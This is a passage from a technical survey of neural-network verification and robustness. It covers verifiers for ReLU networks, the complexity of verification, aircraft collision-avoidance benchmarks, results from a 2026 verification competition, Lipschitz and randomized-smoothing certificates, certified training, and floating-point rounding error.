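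Interval optimisers also use derivatives. If a function never decreases in one variable over a box, its maximum lies on the face where that variable is largest, so the program can ignore the rest of the box. This test solves the example without splitting. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so the slope of *y* with respect to *x*₁ lies between 0 and 2, and *y* reaches its maximum at *x*₁ = 1. There the inputs to the ReLUs are 1 + *x*₂ and 1 − *x*₂. Neither can be negative, so *y* = (1 + *x*₂) + (1 − *x*₂) = 2.

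This is seldom so easy with trained networks. The slope with respect to one input is a sum over many paths, with weights of both signs, and each unstable ReLU on a path multiplies that path's term by an unknown factor between 0 and 1. Unless the box is very small, the possible slopes usually include zero. Interval Newton methods, which can prove that a small box contains exactly one stationary point, are also of little use because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece.

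Splitting a ReLU network into cases by the signs of its neurons' inputs gives a finite list, and checking every case leaves nothing undecided. A general smooth function has no such list, so an interval optimiser normally stops at a chosen tolerance and may leave a cluster of tiny undecided boxes around the optimum.

### Integer programs and SMT solvers

Instead of writing a special search, one can translate the network into a form that existing solvers accept. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. Take a ReLU whose input *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, call its output *h*, and add a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

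*h* ≥ 0,  *h* ≥ *z*,  *h* ≤ *u*δ,  *h* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces *h* = *z* and setting δ = 0 forces *h* = 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. If δ may also take values between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle used in linear relaxation. Solvers start with this looser problem, which in the example has a maximum of 3 at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, with both switches at 0.75. They then branch on a switch, which amounts to splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input.

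A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that every solution with whole-number switches satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. One example is the two-ReLU constraint from the previous section, *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2 + 1. At the fractional solution the left side is 3 and the right side is 2, so adding the constraint removes that solution and lowers the maximum to 2 without branching. The verifier can also derive cuts from its search. If it has ruled out every case in which the first ReLU is on and the second is off, it can add δ₁ ≤ δ₂, which carries the same information as a learned conflict. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses cuts inferred in this way. For smaller networks, it also computes tight values of *l* and *u* with α-CROWN, then passes the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver.

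The other common translation is for SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. The obvious encoding treats every ReLU as an either-or choice, so the solver may have to check all 2ⁿ cases for *n* ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases by postponing the choices. It extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear constraints, by letting a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input.

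Suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and we want to know whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, which requires the first ReLU to output 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, and then raises *x* to 0.5 to match. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found such an input without splitting. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

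The Reluplex paper compares its solver with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about aircraft networks, allowing four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi answered three within a second or so and ran out of time on the other five, apparently because those required splitting into cases. Two SMT solvers answered two questions each, and the other two solvers answered none.

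### Why no method is always fast

A verification question can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*". This clause fails only when *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, and the unit ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network can add up such units, one per clause, and subtract the total from 1 to get its first output. Because the inputs could also be fractions between 0 and 1, the second output adds up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if every variable is 0 or 1. The verification question is whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a program that could always answer the question quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

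This makes finding a violation at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The search for a violation is also in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that proving this by guessing a counterexample and running the network on it requires a limit on how many digits the counterexample's real numbers need. One solution is to guess the signs of the ReLUs' inputs instead and solve the linear program that remains.

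Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is just as hard for networks with only one layer and simple specifications. An expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem is in NP for all piecewise-linear activation functions and supplies a proof of a polynomial bound missing from an earlier argument.

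NP-completeness does not establish how long the worst cases must take, so researchers used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time exponential in *n*. Because the encoding needs only two hidden units per variable and one per clause, the hypothesis implied that verification takes time exponential in the number of hidden units. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), notes that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds that rested on the hypothesis, including the one for verification, are no longer supported. NP-completeness still holds, since it depends only on translations between problems, and P versus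 NP remains open. The refutation does not directly provide a fast verifier, because translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT may take far more variables than the network has ReLUs, which could cancel the gain.

In *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, Crook, Morgan and colleagues study what a program with unlimited time could find out about a classifier, assuming only that the classifier is computable. They prove that such a program can settle local robustness except in borderline cases. For example, it may never answer if a different label first appears at exactly the permitted distance, because no finite number of digits can establish that two real numbers are equal. ReLU networks with rational weights don't have this problem, since a linear program with rational coefficients can be solved exactly.

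These results all concern the worst case. The 2026 verification competition included 100 randomly generated 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks, and four tools solved all of them.

### Aircraft collision avoidance, 2017 to 2026

The best record of progress comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a problem for certified aircraft hardware, and explored replacing it with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out faults between the simulated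 cases.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and tested each on the networks it applied to, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in 5. In 84 of the proofs, it showed that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in specified conditions. The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total, and one of them took just over two days. For the first property, Reluplex needed an average of about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns.

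Almost all the refutations concerned one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring instruction when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks checked. The engineers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous instruction, and may therefore keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The fault was in the specification, and the verifier could not have detected it.

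The 2026 competition turned the same ten properties into 186 questions by checking the first four on all 45 networks. Ladner and colleagues set a limit of 116 seconds for each question, and three tools answered all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 refutations. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the first property and failed on four networks, whereas PyRAT proved it for all 45 in under three seconds each. Vibecheck, another competitor, took 8.4 seconds on the question that had previously taken two days. The one property that Reluplex could neither prove nor refute on any network was that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. It is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Some of the improvement is due to hardware, because the newer tools ran on GPUs, but much of the rest is due to combining splitting with good bounds. SuperSimple, the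 entrant that used bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 questions where the property holds.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered in 2026, compared with seven the year before. They ran on rented machines of equal cost, and whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, normally adding up to no more than six hours. The main track had 24 benchmarks, each with the support of at least half the participants, and 3,373 questions. A smaller track had six benchmarks and 245 questions. Each benchmark counted equally, with 100 points for the best tool and proportionally fewer for the others. As a wrong answer cancelled out fifteen correct ones, some tools scored much lower than their number of solved questions would suggest. The main-track results for the top four tools and SuperSimple were:

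| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Share of questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. When a property is false, following the network's gradient usually finds a violation quickly. Splitting matters mainly when the property is true, because the verifier must then account for every input.

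α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers describe a way to discard parts of a case that they have already proved safe. On networks that certify the stability of a controller, this cut the total running time by more than half. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

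The people who proposed the benchmarks chose networks and time limits with these tools in mind, so the winner's 94% is not a success rate for networks in general. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran a more demanding test while preparing one of the benchmarks. He trained six image classifiers by a method meant to make them robust and easy to verify, then used α,β-CROWN to check the local robustness of each on 10,000 test images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (5%) timed out.

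The timeouts were concentrated in a wide network, and there were enough of them to prevent a comparison with the ordinary version. On the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, with colour changes of up to 2/255, the ordinary network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and 6.6% of its questions timed out. The wider one had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and 14.3% of its questions timed out. If every unanswered question had a favourable answer, the accuracies would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network would be ahead.

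### What verifiers can settle, and what users ask

The winner's results on seven benchmarks show which networks are within reach:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Quadrotor stability | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
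| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Kaulen's robustly trained classifiers | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verifiers now routinely settle questions about networks with a few dozen inputs and up to a few hundred ReLUs. They can also handle image classifiers with millions of weights if the permitted changes to the image are small, though a fair number of questions remain open. The table understates the success rate on ordinary images because the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks leave out easy images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. They counted under the rules because nobody produced a counterexample, which is weaker evidence than a checked proof.

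The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights and intermediate values to +1 or −1 so that they can run on cheap hardware. No tool proved any property of them. These networks replace ReLU with a function that jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so when a unit's input might have either sign, the verifier has to allow for a wide range of outputs.

Many users want to check something other than the effect of small independent changes to every pixel. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, proposed a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last. Its engineers ask whether the estimate moves in the right direction as a sensor reading rises or falls, and whether it stays within an expected range under stated conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 of these questions. Database engineers similarly need a network that estimates the size of a search result to give a larger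 estimate for a broader search. Checking such a requirement means comparing two runs of the same network. The competition's query language, VNN-LIB, has supported these comparisons directly only since 2026. A new benchmark applied them to the aircraft networks, and four tools refuted all 50 of its properties.

Other questions are meant to represent realistic changes. In one benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks that the classifier still reads them correctly. In another, the verifier checks whether an indoor robot will still recognise an object after its camera moves, though the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The sentence classifiers detect, for instance, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each test sentence, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases, converted them to lists of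 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. A proof covers every paraphrase inside the box. A counterexample is harder to interpret, because most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence anyone has written.

Verifiers can also help explain a decision. The user fixes some of the pixels in an image, lets the others take any value, and asks whether the label can change. If it can't, the fixed pixels are sufficient for the decision, and the user can repeat the question with fewer of them until the set is minimal. This takes many closely related questions. Elsaleh and colleagues also tested their learned conflicts on this task.

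Crook and colleagues also ask whether adding one more training example could change the label a model gives to a particular input. They prove that, under mild conditions, a program can settle this too, again except in borderline cases. Their procedures are theoretical and not meant to be run. For a large neural network, a program would have to consider every model that training could produce with one extra example, whereas the tools in the competition take the trained weights as given.

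## Sensitivity to small changes in the input

When a verifier refutes local robustness, it returns an adversarial example, an input almost identical to a correctly classified one but given a different label. Many trained image classifiers have such inputs, often with changes too small to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) describes them as the worst case of ordinary noise. They are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless the change is large, so test accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a classifier has them.

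### Ill-conditioned problem or unstable algorithm?

When an answer is badly wrong, numerical analysts ask whether the problem or the algorithm caused the error. No algorithm can make up for an ill-conditioned problem, meaning one with a large condition number. But an unstable algorithm can give a badly wrong answer even when the problem is well-conditioned. For example, the equation *x*² − 10⁸*x* + 1 = 0 has a root very close to 10⁻⁸. In double precision the textbook formula gives 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, which is 25% too small. Dividing 1 by the larger root gives the smaller root to nearly full accuracy, which shows that the formula caused the error.

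Whether an adversarial example reflects an ill-conditioned problem or an unstable algorithm depends on how the problem is defined. If the problem is to recognise the animal in a clear photograph, it is well conditioned, because an invisible change doesn't turn a dog into a cat. A network that labels the changed photograph "cat" has a large backward error, since no photograph close to it shows a cat, and so the trained network is an unstable algorithm for this problem.

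Suppose instead that the problem is to evaluate the network's own formula. A computer usually does this accurately, but the exact value of the formula changes sharply near the photograph. The formula is therefore ill-conditioned there, and computing with more digits would not help. The two diagnoses are compatible, because training has produced an ill-conditioned function as an approximation to a well-conditioned one. Unlike the ill-conditioning of the subtraction 1.0000 − 1.0012, this might be remedied by training a different network. However, the first diagnosis rests on human judgement, and some inputs, such as a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, are hard for people too.

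### Condition numbers for networks

In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023; Desmond Higham, not the Nicholas Higham cited earlier) treat an attack as a backward-error calculation. They choose a wrong label and look for the smallest change to the image that makes the network output exactly that label. Their algorithm replaces the network with a linear approximation near the image, solves a least-squares problem and takes a small step. It repeats this process about 30 times. In one version, each pixel may change only in proportion to its value. The empty background of a handwritten digit has the value zero, so it stays unchanged, and the altered digit looks as if someone had written it with a blotchy pen.

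They also extend the condition number to a network *F* with many inputs and outputs:

μ(*x*) = ‖**J**‖ ‖*x*‖ / ‖*F*(*x*)‖,

where **J** is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and ‖**J**‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. They computed μ for 1,000 correctly classified digits and compared it with the size of the smallest successful attack they had found. The correlation was −0.52, so digits with larger condition numbers tended to need smaller attacks, but only loosely. For the ink-only attacks the correlations were −0.33 and −0.34, perhaps because those changes were larger and the linear approximation less accurate.

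A more basic reason to expect a weak relationship is that the condition number measures how fast the scores move, but not the gap between the highest score and the others. Whether the label changes depends on both, because another score has to overtake the highest one. For example, adding 1,000 to every score would make μ much smaller without changing any label or the size of any attack.

*Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) bounds the largest condition number over all inputs by a product over the layers. Each weight matrix contributes the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. The bound needs some care because the relative change in a layer's output has no limit where the layer turns a nonzero input into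 zero. ReLU can do this, and a matrix with more inputs than outputs always does it to some nonzero inputs.

The ratio is still informative about individual layers. Savostianova and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small digit classifier, with weight matrices restricted to low rank, which removed 80% of the parameters. The layers' condition numbers grew moderately in the full network but rose sharply in the compressed networks, which were also easier to attack. Their remedy keeps the singular values within a narrow band during training. Compression can therefore make a network more fragile without lowering its test accuracy.

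### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz certificate takes the gap between the class scores into account. Consider a two-class classifier that outputs the difference between the two scores and uses its sign to choose the label. Suppose moving the input by a distance *d* changes this output by at most *Ld*, where *L* is called a Lipschitz constant. If the output is currently *g*, it can't reach zero until the input has moved by at least *g*/*L*, so the label can't change within that radius.

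Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a valid *L*, because the norm of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Three layers of norm 2 give *L* ≤ 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a gap of 2 then certifies a radius of 2/8 = 0.25.

When a model has one output per class, one score can fall while another rises, so if the whole list of scores moves by a distance *d*, the gap between two of them can change by as much as √2*d*. Brau and colleagues' theorem for this case therefore also divides by √2, which reduces the certified radius to about 0.18. The figure of 0.25 is correct when the limit of 8 applies to changes in the gap itself.

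The product of the layers' norms is usually a loose bound because each norm describes only the direction its layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one input and halves the other, the second layer does the reverse, and the third doubles the first value and ignores the other. Each layer has norm 2, so the product is 8, but together the layers only double the first input and ignore the second, so the true constant is 2. A gap of 2 is therefore safe to a radius of 1, while the product certifies a radius of only 1/4. A Lipschitz constant of this kind must also hold over the entire input space, including places where the network is far steeper than it is near the image being checked.

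### Networks built to have a small constant

Designers can avoid most of this slack by making every weight matrix orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so its norm is 1, and so is the norm of any product of such matrices. Adding a penalty during training makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. A formula such as exp(**θ** − **θ**ᵀ) turns any square matrix **θ** into an orthogonal one, but the computer has to evaluate it throughout training. The training procedure can also step directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

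In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) took this last approach and found a fast approximation for the small steps typical of large networks. Their networks have up to 2 billion parameters, about fifteen times as many as the largest in the verification competition. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a small photograph with 3,072 colour values, a radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 units on its scale of 0 to 255, or all of them to change by about two thirds of a unit.

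| Images | Parameters | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reported the first deterministic certificates for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Larger networks do better, but the gain is uneven. An earlier network with 86 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 40.7% at the smaller radius, only half a point below the 2-billion-parameter network, though its developers had trained it on additional computer-generated images. At a radius of 1, the best earlier figure that Hu and colleagues list is 14.2%.

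These certificates take very little computation. After one run of the network, subtracting the second-highest score from the highest and dividing by a known constant gives a safe radius for that input. In numerical analysis, the constant is called an a priori bound and the radius an a posteriori bound. A deployed classifier could report the radius with every answer, including answers about images its developers never saw. However, the theory assumes exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found certificates that rounding makes false.

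Transformers don't fit this scheme because their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so the slope has no upper limit over the whole input space. Verifiers can still bound small transformers, because verification needs a limit on the slope only over a small region. Designers have tried replacing attention with versions that have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

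### Randomized smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter described a method in 2019 that works with any classifier, whatever its size or design. Instead of classifying an image once, the program adds random noise to many copies, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every colour value. If the winning label has probability *p* > ½ under this noise, the vote cannot change within the Euclidean radius

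*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The formula comes from the case of a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at distance *R* from the image. A noisy copy stays on the right side with probability Φ(*R*/σ), and solving *p* = Φ(*R*/σ) for *R* gives the formula. Cohen and colleagues proved that the flat boundary is the worst case, so any other classifier with the same *p* has a vote that is at least as stable. The result can also be read as a Lipschitz certificate, in which Φ⁻¹(*p*) serves as the gap and changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Numerical analysts similarly regularise ill-conditioned problems by solving a nearby problem that is better behaved.

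Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a real network, so the program estimates it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses σ = 0.25, takes the most common label among 100 noisy copies, and then estimates its probability from 10,000 more. The program calculates a lower confidence limit for *p* with an error probability of 0.001, and abstains if the limit is below ½. If 9,900 of the 10,000 copies get the same label, the limit is about 0.9865 and the certified radius about 0.55. Even if all 10,000 get the same label, the certified radius is only 0.80, and ten times as many copies would raise this to 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

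The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being unjustified because of an unlucky sample, so a test on 10,000 images can be expected to produce up to ten unjustified certificates. Statistical theory limits this error rate in advance, which it did not do for the tuned safety factor in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier. The certificate also applies only to the vote, and the original network may be as fragile as before. Keeping the protection in use means running the vote on every image, which takes many evaluations each time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a faster variant, tested on devices as small as a Raspberry Pi 4.

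For a time, smoothing also certified more images than the Lipschitz methods. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports a noticeable gap, but points out that nobody had shown it to be unavoidable for methods that give a deterministic guarantee.

### Training for provable robustness

The benchmarks in the verification competition mostly limit the change to each colour value separately, as in the 1/255 and 2/255 examples above. For this kind of change, the main approach is to train an ordinary ReLU network so that a verifier can prove it robust.

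Adversarial training searches for a damaging change to each training image and adjusts the weights to withstand it. The search can miss a worse change, so this minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and provides no guarantee. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, computed by propagating bounds through the network at every training step. Interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds but works best for certified training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to its relatively smooth and continuous bounds, which make the training loss easier to minimise.

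Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces accuracy. To preserve more of it, two recent methods change the loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial loss, while SABR computes intervals only over a small box around the damaging image. Neither loss is a strict upper bound, so a complete verifier has to check the finished network. De Palma adds an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network learns to imitate the teacher's internal features, while a certified-training loss keeps it verifiable.

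The following CIFAR-10 results come from De Palma and from the benchmark models that Ladner and colleagues list. The attack column gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| Network | Change per colour value | Standard accuracy | Under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma's teacher | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
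| De Palma's student | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Benchmark model | 2/255 | 83.54% | not given | 66.04% |
| De Palma's teacher | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| De Palma's student | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| Benchmark model | 8/255 | 57.19% | not given | 35.49% |

At 8/255, making robustness provable lowers standard accuracy by 23 percentage points. The teacher's certified accuracy is 0.0% because the verifier proved none of the first 500 images robust within ten minutes each. The teacher may still be robust on some images, up to roughly the 42% on which the attacks failed. The student is somewhat less accurate under attack than the teacher, but almost all of its robustness is provable. The share of images the verifier can certify is about one percentage point below the share that attacks fail to break.

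Progress has been uneven. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods with equal care and compared the full range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. The newer methods were better at 2/255. At 8/255 the differences were modest, and plain interval training from 2019 was still among the best choices when standard accuracy came first. De Palma notes that networks with Lipschitz constraints do better than ReLU networks at this radius, so the table does not show the best available results.

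Researchers commonly choose their training settings by looking at results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation images instead, every method's trade-offs got worse, and they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated performance. The proofs for individual images remain valid, but the certified accuracy reported in those evaluations is a poor estimate of certified accuracy on new images. Verification is also slow. Verifying the SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, though a limit of 100 seconds took only 227 hours and produced the same trade-off curve.

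### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Better training may not always be possible, even where a good network exists. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved this in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). They study inverse problems, such as reconstructing a scan from fewer measurements than it has pixels. They define the correct reconstruction as the solution of a standard optimisation problem, for example finding the candidate with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the measurements.

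For any whole number *K* above 2, there is a class of well-conditioned problems for which accurate, stable networks exist, but no training algorithm, even a randomised one, can produce a network correct to *K* digits with a probability above one half on every problem in the class. Some algorithm can reach *K* − 1 digits, but any such algorithm may need arbitrarily many training samples. For *K* − 2 digits, a fixed number of training samples is enough.

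The difficulty arises even in a problem with two unknowns: minimise |*x*₁| + |*x*₂| subject to *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ = 1, where both coefficients are close to 1. If *a*₁ is larger, the solution is (1/*a*₁, 0). If *a*₂ is larger, it is (0, 1/*a*₂). If they are equal, any weighted average of the two is a solution. Suppose an algorithm can read two equal coefficients to as many digits as it requests. It has to stop reading at some point and give an answer. The digits it has read also fit a problem in which *a*₁ is slightly larger and one in which *a*₂ is. The solutions to those two problems lie about 1.4 apart, so the answer must be badly wrong for at least one of them. With 0.001 on the right-hand side instead of 1, the solutions are only 0.0014 apart. Answering halfway between them then guarantees an error below 0.001, but no algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.0001.

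For each pair of coefficients, there is a network that returns a correct solution. It is hard to find out which network that is when the coefficients might be equal, much as Crook and colleagues' procedures could not settle borderline cases of robustness. The condition number does not reveal this difficulty, because it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes and misses a jump a short distance away.

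How much this matters in practice depends on the theorem's assumptions. The assumption that the algorithm never sees exact data is realistic, since computers round and instruments have errors. But the theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every algorithm fails on some input in the class, but not how often an algorithm would fail on real scans. It also concerns the distance to the exact solution of the optimisation problem. Near a tie, both candidates have almost the same sum of absolute values, so either is good enough for a user who needs only a nearly optimal value. A radiologist wants the true image, which may not be the exact solution.

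The theorem doesn't cover image classifiers, so it can't explain their adversarial examples. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) gives a related result for classifiers. For certain classification problems, training with a fixed architecture gives a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks with other dimensions exist.

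Colbrook and colleagues also identify conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable network for an inverse problem. Their FIRENETs are networks built from the steps of an iterative optimisation method, so their accuracy and stability follow from a proof about that method. Each further correct digit takes a roughly constant number of extra layers.

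## Rounding error and the network that actually runs

Most of the verifiers and certificates described so far treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. But a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. A proof about the formula therefore covers the running program only if someone also accounts for the rounding.

### How rounding errors add up

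The standard model of floating-point arithmetic describes one operation at a time. If "op" is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl(·) is the computed result, then

fl(*a* op *b*) = (*a* op *b*)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ *u*,

provided the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format. The unit roundoff *u* is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻⁸ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning.

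A unit in a network multiplies *n* inputs by *n* weights and adds up the products. Each product goes through at most *n* roundings, one when the computer forms it and up to *n* − 1 during the additions. It therefore enters the total multiplied by up to *n* factors of the form 1 + δ. If *nu* < 1, these factors together differ from 1 by at most

γₙ = *nu*/(1 − *nu*).

The computed total is thus exactly right for a unit whose weights each differ from the actual ones by a relative amount of at most γₙ. This bounds the backward error. The forward error is at most γₙ times the sum of the products' absolute values. That sum can be much larger than the total if positive and negative products cancel.

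For sums of 1,024 terms, the numbers are:

| Format | *u* | *nu* | Worst case, γₙ | Estimate, √*n* *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| IEEE 16-bit | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.016 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 4 | none | 0.125 |

In bfloat16 *nu* exceeds 1, so the worst-case bound does not apply, and the actual error can be large. For example, adding 1 to a running total 1,024 times, starting from zero, gives 256 instead of 1,024. bfloat16 keeps eight significant bits, so the next number it can represent after 256 is 258. The sum 256 + 1 lies exactly halfway between them and rounds back to 256, so the total stays there.

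The last column assumes that rounding errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel and their sum typically grows with √*n* rather than *n*. In the example, every error has the same sign, so the relative error is 0.75, six times the estimate.

Hardware designers reduce the problem by adding in a more precise format than the one that holds the inputs. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2024) analyses this kind of operation, including the version in Nvidia's tensor cores. The product of two bfloat16 numbers needs at most 16 significant bits, and the 32-bit format holds 24, so the multiplications are exact. The 1,024 ones then add up correctly, and the worst-case error for a 1,024-term sum is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ from the additions, plus at most 0.004 if the program rounds the total back to bfloat16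 at the end.

### A network with slightly different weights

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, extend this analysis from one sum to a whole network. Write the exact output as

**y** = φₚ(**A**ₚ … φ₂(**A**₂ φ₁(**A**₁**x**))),

where the **A**ᵢ are the weight matrices, with the added constants folded in, and the φᵢ are the activation functions. They prove that the computed output is

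**ŷ** = φₚ((**A**ₚ + Δ**A**ₚ) … φ₂((**A**₂ + Δ**A**₂) φ₁((**A**₁ + Δ**A**₁)**x**))).

The computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. The relative change in each weight is at most γₘ with *m* = *n* + ℓ/κ, where *n* is the number of inputs to the layer. The computer evaluates the activation function with a relative error of at most ℓ*u*, and κ is the function's condition number.

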